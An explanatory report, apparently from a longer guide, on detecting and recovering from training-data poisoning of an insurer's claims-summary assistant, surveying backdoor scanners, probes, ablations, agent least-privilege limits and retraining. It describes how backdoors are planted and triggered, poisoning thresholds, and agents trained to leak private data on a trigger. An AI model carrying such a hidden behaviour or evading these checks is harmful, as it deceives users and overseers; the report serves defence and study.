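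Varying the test letters makes testers more likely to find a backdoor by accident, because many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random fragments of a five-token trigger. A single token activated the backdoor about half the time in Gemma-3-270m, a very small model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position hardly mattered and that some alternative words also worked. Variation helps with some models more than others. Souly and colleagues' Llama model mostly ignored a phrase similar to its trigger.

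The insurer can change the names, dates and places in a letter, turn an email into a scanned form, add a reply chain, or put the same facts in a different order. It should keep the original wording of its instructions in part of the test, since the poison's effect can depend on that wording too. It should also test with the system prompt it will use in practice.

The insurer also has the training data, which many auditors lack. If a worker put a trigger in their letters, the data still contains it. If 100 of the vendor's 6,000 letters contain the trigger, a random sample of 300 has an over 99% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 3% for the 3,000 ordinary letters. The insurer can run all 6,000 through the assistant and through a model that was never trained on them, and have someone read the summaries that differ in substance.

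### Retraining without one source

That second model comes from repeating the training with one source left out. For each source, the quantity of interest is

effect of a source = failure rate with all the data − failure rate without that source

The insurer's three sources require three extra mixtures. Here are invented results for 400 new letters about water damage, where a failure is a summary that recommends a firm the customer never mentioned:

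| Training data | Examples | Failures in 400 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20,000 | 12 (3.0%) |
| Without the vendor | 14,000 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Without the public dataset | 18,000 | 11 (2.8%) |
| Without staff | 8,000 | 30 (7.5%) |

The vendor's data appears to be the cause, since the failures nearly disappear without it. Leaving out the public dataset makes almost no difference. Leaving out the staff examples makes the failures worse, as one would expect if honest staff summaries of water-damage letters had been weakening the effect of the poisoned examples.

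Because both models summarised the same 400 letters, the insurer can compare them letter by letter using the exact McNemar test. Suppose that both the full model and the vendor-free model recommended a firm in summarising one letter, only the full model did so for 11 others, and only the vendor-free model did so for one more. If the models had the same tendency to recommend a firm, either model would be equally likely to be the one that did so on each of the 12 letters where they differ. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would then occur about 0.6% of the time.

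The difference between the two models might have causes other than the vendor's data. Training on the same examples in a different order also gives a slightly different model, so the insurer should train each mixture about three times. To control for the size of the dataset, it should also train a model without 6,000 examples chosen at random from all three sources. This control would keep about 70 of the dishonest worker's 100 examples. If the control still recommends firms in about 3% of summaries, the smaller dataset doesn't explain the drop to 0.5%.

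Twenty subjects and three sources give 60 comparisons, about three of which would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Any suspicious difference therefore needs a second test on new letters.

A large effect from leaving out a source doesn't prove that the source contains the poison. Because of homeopathic learning, leaving out the honest staff data might make a vendor worker's backdoor disappear. If two sources contain the same poison, leaving out either one may change little. The insurer can still use the comparison to decide which source to read first.

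Training a model on the vendor's 6,000 examples alone would take less compute, but it could miss poison that only works when mixed with clean data. It could also exaggerate the effect of poison that depends on its share of the data, like the sentiment that Draganov and colleagues planted. The insurer plans to release a model trained on the full mixture and needs to know what the vendor's data adds to that model.

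### Localize-and-Detect: finding a poisoned task

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) also compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, to detect poison that has no trigger and affects a whole task. It assumes that the auditor knows neither the affected task nor the planted content.

The auditor starts with a long list of candidate tasks, 141 in the experiments, with up to 30 prompts for each. The base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens for every prompt. Both models then read this same text, and at each position the auditor records the probabilities they give to the next token. If P is the fine-tuned model's distribution, Q the base model's and M the average of the two, the difference at that position is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

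D = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log(P/M), weighted by P. D is 0 when the models' probabilities are identical and 0.69 when the models have no likely token in common. If one model gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the other gives them 10% and 90%, D is about 0.37. The auditor averages D over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest scores.

Fine-tuning on unpoisoned data also produces high scores, so the second stage examines the models' responses. The base and fine-tuned models each produce 90 responses per shortlisted task. The software searches for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses and never appear in the base model's. Each string must also include a meaningful word that is not in the prompt. If one such string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the method reports that model as poisoned.

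Localize-and-Detect was tested on 108 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct models poisoned with a PoisonForge-style attack, which added 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. It identified the right task for 56 of them, including 45 of the 53 models in which the attack had worked well, with the planted content appearing in at least 60% of responses. For 108 Qwen2.5-7B models, it identified the right task 61 times. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" recurred in that model's summaries of dialogues.

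Each stage depends on the other. When the method skipped the shortlist and searched all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models as poisoned and found the right task for only 16 poisoned ones. When the candidate list omitted the poisoned task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Given the right task, the second stage detected 15 of 18 poisoned models from responses of up to 1,024 tokens, but only 7 from responses of up to 128.

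The method doesn't require access to the model's weights. The first stage worked about as well with only the five most likely tokens at each position, which many hosted services provide, and the second stage needs only text. Comparing the models' internal activity, which does require the weights, put the right task on the shortlist for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 when using next-token probabilities.

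With clean fine-tuned models as an extra reference, the shortlist included the right task every time. But the internal signal also ranked that task first in clean models trained on it, so it showed what a model had been trained on rather than whether the data was poisoned.

For the insurer, the candidate tasks would be subjects such as burst pipes or stolen bicycles. The assistant trained without the vendor's data would be a better reference than the base model, because it has learned the honest house style and would use most of the same stock phrases as the model being tested. The 60% threshold is far too high to catch a firm that appears in 3% of summaries, so the insurer would have to look for company names directly and set a much lower threshold. Nobody has tested the method in this form. It can't find a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test letters, and an attacker who knows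 how it works can sometimes evade detection.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed a scanner for backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write whatever follows. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. The resulting text often includes whole poisoned examples.
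2. It groups similar texts and extracts the strings that recur most often in the largest group.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. It compares the model's responses with and without each of these ten. If one of them changes the responses enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signals:

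score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log p(usual answer)

Attention measures how strongly the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the other text. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular output. The last term falls when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each signal.

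The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In one case it recovered a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code, which was enough to expose the backdoor.

The first three steps of the scanner need no knowledge of the target behaviour, though Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner. In the fourth step, they used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a user has to choose a suitable measure for any other behaviour.

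Microsoft's team told The Hacker News (2026) that the three signals could reliably flag backdoors. Independent results are weaker. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea ran the released scanner on four models with explicit triggers, and it detected two. It flagged none of 18 models with a poisoned task, which have no trigger phrase to find. Backdoors related to a topic are also difficult to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, which produced only one relevant text in 512 attempts. Those attempts used a single sampling setting, so the search was less thorough than the scanner's.

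The scanner needs the model files, which a customer of a hosted service usually can't get. An insurer that trains its own model could skip the first two steps, because it already has the training examples and doesn't need to extract them from the model. It could put the phrases that recur in each worker's letters straight into the third step. Some of the scanner's failures happened because the trigger never made it onto the candidate list. This approach would avoid that problem, but it is untested.

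Searching for a trigger without such a list often finds other strings instead. Hughes and colleagues tried more than 12,000 candidate strings on their models. The planted trigger usually scored high, but so did many unrelated words, because poisoning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. A search guided by gradients found generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Adding a measure of how each token affects the weights responsible for refusals raised the recovery rate to 42%. Hughes and colleagues assumed throughout that the defender already knew what the attacker wanted the model to do.

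### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple test applied to a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. The developer records this activity for two contrasting sets of inputs, subtracts one average from the other to get a direction v, and scores new activity h by

score = h · v

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) applied probes to models with a known backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning a random prompt that triggered the backdoor scored higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. Probes built from generic contrasts, which contained no information about the trigger, also did well.

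The result is of limited use for a release test because a probe reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt, so the tester must already have included it. Other kinds of poison may also leave a weaker internal signal. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea looked for unusual internal activity in responses containing planted content. Across 9,720 responses, their measure reached an AUROC of 0.519, barely better than guessing. A summary that recommends a repair firm is more like those responses than like a sudden switch to openly hostile output.

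A defender who can detect a backdoor with a probe may not be able to switch it off by steering, which means pushing the model's activity the other way. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested steering on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction built from the questions in Anthropic's probe study worked no better than steering in random directions. No single intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but the defender would first have to know the trigger, which is the harder problem. The researchers add that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

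*LLM Forensics* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

Some newer methods compare whole models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes training a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then looking for inputs on which the two still differ. Only one of the 512 texts from the Harry Potter model was relevant, and it ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so a person would still have had to recognise it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in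 the base model, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. These methods need the weights of both models.

### Audits by another model

A language model can also question the assistant. Draganov and colleagues audited their poisoned models with Petri, a tool in which one model conducts a long, probing conversation and another judges the transcript. They also asked the poisoned models directly about their favourite things. In a third audit, they wrote the opening words of a response, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish the sentence. The first two audits need only normal access to the model, while the third worked only on open-weight models.

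These audits sometimes revealed that an attack had taken place, but they did worse when the behaviour appeared only in response to a trigger. Like a human tester, the auditing model can't easily find a secret phrase by chance.

An audit is more useful if it is narrow. The insurer can ask another model to write 500 letters designed to get the assistant to recommend a firm, play down a claim or omit a reason for suspicion, rather than to look for anything suspicious. The assistant summarises claims and doesn't hold conversations, so these letters test it better than questions about its loyalties would.

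ICLScan, another method that doesn't need access to the model's weights, puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt. The idea, explained in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), is that a model with a backdoor learns a second one from a few examples more readily than a clean model does. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, ICLScan detected between 0% and 67% of the backdoored models, depending on the model family, and only when they specified exactly what the hidden behaviour was.

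| Method | Access needed | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the base model or a model trained without one source | Responses; the data and the ability to retrain for the second comparison | Any behaviour that the test letters bring out | Depends on having the trigger in the letters |
| Localize-and-Detect | Responses and the five most likely tokens from both models | Content that recurs across a task | Misses rare triggers and tasks that are not on its list |
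| Questioning by another model | Responses | Broad preferences and loyalties | Less reliable when there is a trigger |
| ICLScan | Responses | Backdoors with a known behaviour | The tester has to guess the behaviour |
| Trigger reconstruction | Model files | Fixed trigger phrases | Misses poisoned tasks; struggles with topics |
| Probes | Internal activity | Prompts that activate a backdoor | The prompt must contain the trigger |
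| Activation matching and neuron comparison | Weights of both models | Inputs or neurons that behave oddly | Somebody has to interpret the findings |

### How far to trust a published detection rate

A detector's score depends on the backdoored models used to test it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024; published at EMNLP 2025), Yan, Mo and colleagues examined three detectors that had found 69% to 81% of the backdoored models in a standard benchmark. They then varied how intensively they trained their own models on poisoned data. In 12 of 18 settings, both heavier and lighter training than usual made the backdoor harder to detect, and one detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.

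They tested only RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on tasks with two possible answers, so the figures don't apply to a modern assistant. Their attacker also controlled the training, which the vendor's worker doesn't do. But the insurer's case could still fall outside what a detector's designers tried, since the models in that benchmark had poison fractions of 1% to 10%, well above the dishonest worker's.

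The insurer can check its own tests in a similar way. One employee plants a harmless backdoor in a trial copy of the assistant, as in the comparison of LoRA ranks, and a colleague who doesn't know the trigger runs the whole test procedure on it. If the procedure misses a backdoor that is known to work, a clean result on the real assistant is only weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

### The release decision

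Before seeing any results, the insurer should decide which findings would block release, because a team that has already announced a launch date will find reasons to excuse a 3% failure rate.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The assistant shows a forbidden behaviour more often than the reference model, and does so again on new letters | Block |
| A word, phrase or topic reliably changes the summaries, and nobody can trace the change to honest instructions | Block |
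| Leaving out one source clearly changes a sensitive behaviour, and nobody can explain why | Block until someone has read that source's relevant examples |
| A scanner or auditing model raises an alarm, but nobody can reproduce any bad behaviour | Investigate, and repeat the tests on the suspicious subject |
| A general benchmark score changes sharply | Investigate; ordinary fine-tuning can also cause this |
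| A subject has too few test letters for a useful bound | Test more, or keep that subject out of the first release |

If the vendor's data caused the problem, the insurer could release the model trained on the other 14,000 examples. It would first have to run the full procedure on that model, since the vendor may not have been the only source of poison.

A clean result supports only a narrow claim, such as "In 3,000 letters from last year's correspondence, this version of the assistant never recommended a firm that the customer had not mentioned. With 95% confidence, it recommends one in fewer than 0.1% of such letters." The insurer could add the weaker bounds for individual subjects, the results of the comparisons between sources, and whether the testers found the planted backdoor. It can't say that the assistant has no backdoor. It also has to test again whenever it changes the training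 data, the weights or the system prompt.

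## Limiting damage and recovering from a discovered poisoning

The insurer releases its assistant knowing that the tests may have missed a backdoor. The harm a backdoor can do depends on what the assistant can do. If the assistant recommends a repair firm in a summary, the handler can ignore the recommendation. If the assistant could book the repair itself, the insurer might not notice until the invoice arrived.

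### When the model can act

Suppose the insurer turns the assistant into an agent that looks up policies, emails customers and approves small payments. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, reports that a backdoor in such a system can affect its text as well as its tool calls, commands, stored memory and handling of private data.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned agents on recordings of earlier sessions and measured how often a trigger made the agents send a user's private information to an outside server. The benchmarks were τ-Bench, in which the agent handles customer service for a simulated shop by calling tools, and WebArena, in which it carries out tasks on websites.

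The attacker could get in at three points. A dishonest data provider could supply poisoned sessions directly. A model publisher could release a base model that already had a backdoor, which the developer then fine-tuned on clean data. Someone who controlled a web page or tool could use it to cause the "teacher", a stronger model that the developer uses to record training sessions, to take harmful actions. Those actions would then become training examples, even though the attacker had never touched the dataset.

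| Point of entry | Attack success rate on τ-Bench | Attack success rate on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data from a provider | 97.1%, with 100 poisoned sessions added to 4,000 | 99.1%, with 454 poisoned steps added to about 45,000 |
| Base model with a backdoor | Above 90% after clean fine-tuning | 100% after clean fine-tuning |
| Misled teacher | 100%, with 200 poisoned sessions in 4,000 | 91.7%, with 1,242 poisoned steps in about 54,000 |

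The counts for the two benchmarks aren't comparable because a τ-Bench example is a whole session and a WebArena example is a single step. The base models also had unusually strong backdoors, because the researchers had poisoned half of the training data for one benchmark and a quarter for the other.

On τ-Bench, the attack had no effect with 40 poisoned sessions, succeeded 1% of the time with 80, and succeeded 97% of the time with 100. The vendor's dishonest worker has a quota of 100. Lowering the quota to 40 wouldn't make the insurer safe, because the threshold could differ for another task or model. On WebArena, the attack needed at least 225 poisoned steps to have any effect. Larger models were no more resistant. With 200 poisoned sessions, the attack succeeded 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

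The figures for the misled teacher include some ordinary prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a web page or tool result. The tests used the same text that misled the teacher as the trigger, and the smaller models obeyed it 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena even before fine-tuning. Training on the teacher's sessions made them far more likely to obey it.

The poisoned agents did their normal work as well as agents trained on clean data. On τ-Bench, fine-tuning on the misled teacher's sessions raised the share of completed tasks from 23% to 44%, so a developer would have seen only an improvement. When the researchers changed the harmful action to visiting the attacker's website, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which a developer would notice quickly.

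Boisvert and colleagues found that none of the safeguards they tested was both dependable and practical. They think defences need to consider the whole session, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on what the user asked for. For example, sending a customer's address to a plumber is fine if the customer has just booked one.

Coding agents are especially risky because running commands is part of their job. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, where an outsider's commands run on the victim's machine.

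Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor by editing a model's stored weights, which a contributor of training examples can't do. In connection with this experiment, Microsoft recommends that developers keep an agent's permissions to a minimum, run any code it writes in a sealed-off environment (a sandbox), limit which outside addresses it can contact, and have a person approve tool calls that could do serious harm. These measures should limit the harm from a backdoor however it got into the model.

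Microsoft also advises developers to compare each checkpoint's weights with those of its declared base model. Editing a model tends to make large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly. Poisoned examples alter the weights through ordinary fine-tuning, so this comparison would probably not reveal them.

### Limits that the model can't override

An instruction in the system prompt not to email strangers isn't a reliable limit, because a model with a backdoor may ignore it. The insurer has to enforce its limits in the software around the model.

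The first limit is least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the access its task requires. The τ-Bench agents could leak data because they had a tool that sent it to any address. The claims assistant needs only to read one claim and write one summary. If the insurer later lets it send emails, the mail software should take the address from the customer's file instead of from the model. Blocking outside connections isn't enough. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an agent could still delete data, change permissions or send private information through an approved email connection.

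The assistant should also have no standing credentials, meaning passwords or access keys that stay valid between tasks. A software attack in November 2026 showed the risk, although it involved no poisoned model. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), two malicious releases of the framework searched developers' machines for stored keys and requested new ones from cloud services. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommended deleting the build environment after each job, letting credentials expire within an hour and blocking connections to unapproved addresses. The same precautions would limit the damage if a backdoor caused an agent to run an attacker's command. For payments, a separate service could hold the bank credentials and accept only requests to pay a particular claim.

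A person should approve any action that the insurer can't undo, such as making a payment or sending an email. Asking handlers to also approve every policy lookup would teach them to approve requests without reading them. The approval screen should show the recipient, the amount and the customer's letter, taken directly from the insurer's records. The assistant's explanation is less useful, because a model with a backdoor could write a convincing reason for a bad payment.

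Ordinary code, which poisoned training data can't change, can check the assistant's output before anyone acts on it. The script that looks for company names missing from the letter can run on every summary, and another can check that each payment goes to the customer's registered account and stays within the policy limit. These scripts would still miss a slanted recommendation for a firm the customer had mentioned, so the insurer should also count how often summaries recommend each firm and investigate a sudden rise.

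Finally, the insurer should log every summary and tool call with the version of the model and system prompt that produced it. If it later discovers a backdoor in the second release, it can find the affected claims without rereading those the first release handled. The logs contain customers' letters, so the insurer should restrict access to them too.

### The recovery procedure

Suppose a handler reports that the assistant has recommended the same repair firm in three summaries, although no customer mentioned it. The insurer can respond by adapting the steps security teams use for other incidents.

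1. **Withdraw or restrict the model.** The insurer disconnects the assistant's tools, cancels its credentials and has handlers read the letters themselves. It shouldn't simply go back to the previous release, which may have trained on the same examples. Changing passwords may not be enough either. In the November attack, the security company StepSecurity warned that replacing stored secrets would not cancel identity tokens that cloud services had already issued.

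2. **Preserve the evidence.** The insurer saves the weights or adapter, the exact dataset, the training code and settings, the system prompt and the logs, and calculates a hash of each file. It also asks the vendor to keep its records. This has to happen before anyone starts cleaning the data.

3. **Reproduce the behaviour.** Staff run the three letters through an isolated copy of the assistant with the original settings. A model can give different answers to the same letter, so one normal summary proves little. If the backdoor works 30% of the time, ten attempts would all miss it with a probability of 0.7^10, or about 3%. Staff should also try the base model. If it recommends the firm too, the letter may contain a prompt injection, and the training data may be innocent. If only the assistant does so, staff can remove parts of the letter one at a time to find the trigger.

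4. **Find every model that trained on the affected data.** These include trial versions, later releases and models that learned from the assistant's own summaries. A small model for the phone team could have inherited the behaviour in this way without ever seeing the vendor's file.

5. **Identify the contributor's other examples.** The insurer removes all of them, including those that look normal, and checks whether the same person used other accounts.

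6. **Retrain from a trusted base model.** The insurer starts from the original weights, after checking their hash, and uses only the remaining data.

7. **Retest.** The three letters come first, followed by all the contributor's letters and the full release procedure.

8. **Notify the people affected.** Handlers need to know which summaries to disregard, and customers may need a correction or compensation. The vendor should warn its other clients, since the same worker may have written examples for them. Some of these messages can't wait until the end. If the assistant has leaked private information, the law may set a deadline for reporting it.

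### The same incident with and without records

With provenance records, the insurer searches its dataset for the firm's name and finds it in 30 summaries by worker 31. The edit log shows that the summaries already contained the name when the worker submitted them, so the vendor's reviewers did not add it. The insurer discards all 100 of worker 31's examples and retrains on the other 19,900. The records also show that only the second release used this version of the dataset.

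Without these records, the same search finds the 30 summaries in the vendor's file, but the insurer can't tell who wrote them. It could delete just those 30, but the worker's other 70 examples might contain a second trigger or recommend the firm without naming it. Unless the vendor can identify the worker, the cautious choice is to discard all 6,000 examples.

| | With provenance records | Without them |
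|---|---|---|
| Examples discarded | 100 | Up to 6,000 |
| Honest workers who lose their examples | None | 59 |
| Examples left for retraining | 19,900 | 14,000 |
| Time to write replacements, at ten minutes each | 17 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Models to withdraw | Those that the records link to the data | Every model that might have used the vendor's file |

Staff could read all 6,000 examples in about 100 hours instead, but they might not recognise every poisoned one. The figure of 100 examples is correct only if worker 31 had just one account. If the vendor finds two more accounts with the same bank details, the insurer should discard 300 examples.

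If the 100 letters are genuine, staff should write new summaries of them instead of leaving them out of the training data, because correctly summarised letters that contain the trigger weaken the effect of any poisoned examples that remain.

### Tracing a known behaviour to its examples

Training-data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a particular behaviour. They can narrow the search when records are poor or the bad examples don't contain an obvious word. Screening has to cover any kind of poison, but after an incident the insurer knows what the model did wrong and can search for examples likely to have caused it.

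CodeTracer, a tool for investigating coding assistants, needs only the training data and a report of one bad answer. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes three stages. A language model first writes a structured summary of what makes the reported code unsafe. A search then selects the 500 training examples whose logic is most similar, and a language model compares each of them with the summary.

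In a test on more than a million Python files with a small number of poisoned ones mixed in, CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned files, and removing the files it identified brought the attack success rate close to zero. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost roughly a third of a dollar. However, the three kinds of unsafe code in the main tests are also common in legitimate programs, so the number of false alarms depends heavily on which legitimate files the test includes. The insurer's case is easier in this respect, because a legitimate claims summary should never recommend a firm that the letter doesn't mention.

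Other methods compare the model's internal activity. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, studied OLMo 2, an open model whose later training used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They calculated one vector of activity differences, a, for test prompts that showed the behaviour and another, b, for each training pair. They then ranked the pairs by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

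The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A high score is a reason to suspect a training pair but doesn't prove that the pair caused the behaviour. The researchers therefore changed the suspicious data and retrained the model to see whether the behaviour changed too.

Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* shows how to make such a test fair. The company removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, then repeated the training from the checkpoint that preceded it. It also repeated the training with the original data for comparison. The insurer could run a smaller test, removing the 100 most suspicious examples in one run and 100 random ones in another.

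Attribution works less well for broad habits. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove habits such as using bold type or presenting both sides of an argument. Filtering out the examples that several attribution methods had identified often had very little effect. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* suggests that this may be because many other examples contain mild versions of the habit that a filter can't easily detect. A worker who promotes one firm has planted a narrower behaviour, so the CodeTracer results are probably a better guide to that case.

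### The GhostBusters experiments

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) tested attribution on poison with no obvious sign in the text. It used the *Phantom Transfer* data, which consists of ordinary answers written by a teacher model with a hidden preference for some subject. A student model trained on these answers picks up the preference. One of the paper's methods, GradDiff, looks for the hidden subject without being given it in advance.

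The detailed results are second-hand, taken from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a joking summary that a language model wrote. The subjects were Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. Each of the 4,000 poisoned answers had a clean counterpart, and Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student. GradDiff produced the themes of US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling, which would give an investigator a good idea of each subject.

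The researchers also tried to remove a known trait by replacing a few poisoned answers with their clean counterparts. Replacing just 1%, or 40 of the 4,000, made a large difference if a good method chose them:

| How the method chose the 1% to replace | Answers that mentioned the subject after retraining |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| By a language-model judge | 54% |
| By MAGIC, an attribution method | 37% |
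| By SwapMagic, the researchers' new method | 31% |

Replacing poisoned answers generally worked better than deleting them. Some of this advantage came simply from adding clean data, since random replacements helped too.

Even the best method left about half of the effect. The researchers also say that their methods took a lot of compute and time, may be hard to apply to the largest models, and were tested under unrealistically favourable conditions, since a real investigator wouldn't have a clean counterpart for every poisoned answer. If all 4,000 answers came from one teacher model, a provenance record would let the developer discard the whole batch, which is easier and more certain than searching for the worst 1%.

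### Why retraining is more certain than patching

If the insurer retrains from trusted weights without the discarded examples, it doesn't need to know what those examples taught. Repairing the existing assistant, for instance by training it further on honest summaries, means removing something the insurer may only partly understand. Staff may have found only one of two triggers, and the repaired model could pass every test for that one while still responding to the other.

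Training a poisoned agent on clean tasks can leave its backdoor almost intact. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned τ-Bench agent on 200 clean tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. After three epochs, the agent completed 45% of tasks, up from 35%, but the attack success rate had fallen only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training tasks didn't contain the trigger, and the reward depended only on completing the task, so the training didn't discourage the hidden behaviour. Many backdoors have also survived further fine-tuning on clean data. Steering the model's internal activity is no easier. Harabor and colleagues got better results only when they built the steering direction from the trigger.

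Retraining won't help if the base model contains the backdoor or if some of the attacker's examples remain in the dataset. Discarding 6,000 examples could even strengthen poison from another source, if honest summaries among them had been counteracting it. The retrained assistant therefore needs the same tests as a new one.

A patch is still useful as a temporary measure. While it retrains, the insurer could leave the current model unchanged and use a script to block every summary that names the suspicious firm. If it trained with LoRA, it can also detach the adapter and use the base model with a written prompt until the new version is ready.

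Some customers of hosted services may be unable to retrain on the same service. This will apply to OpenAI's customers from 6 January 2027. Customers who discover poisoning after that date will have to train a different model elsewhere, so they should keep their own copy of the dataset and test an alternative in advance.
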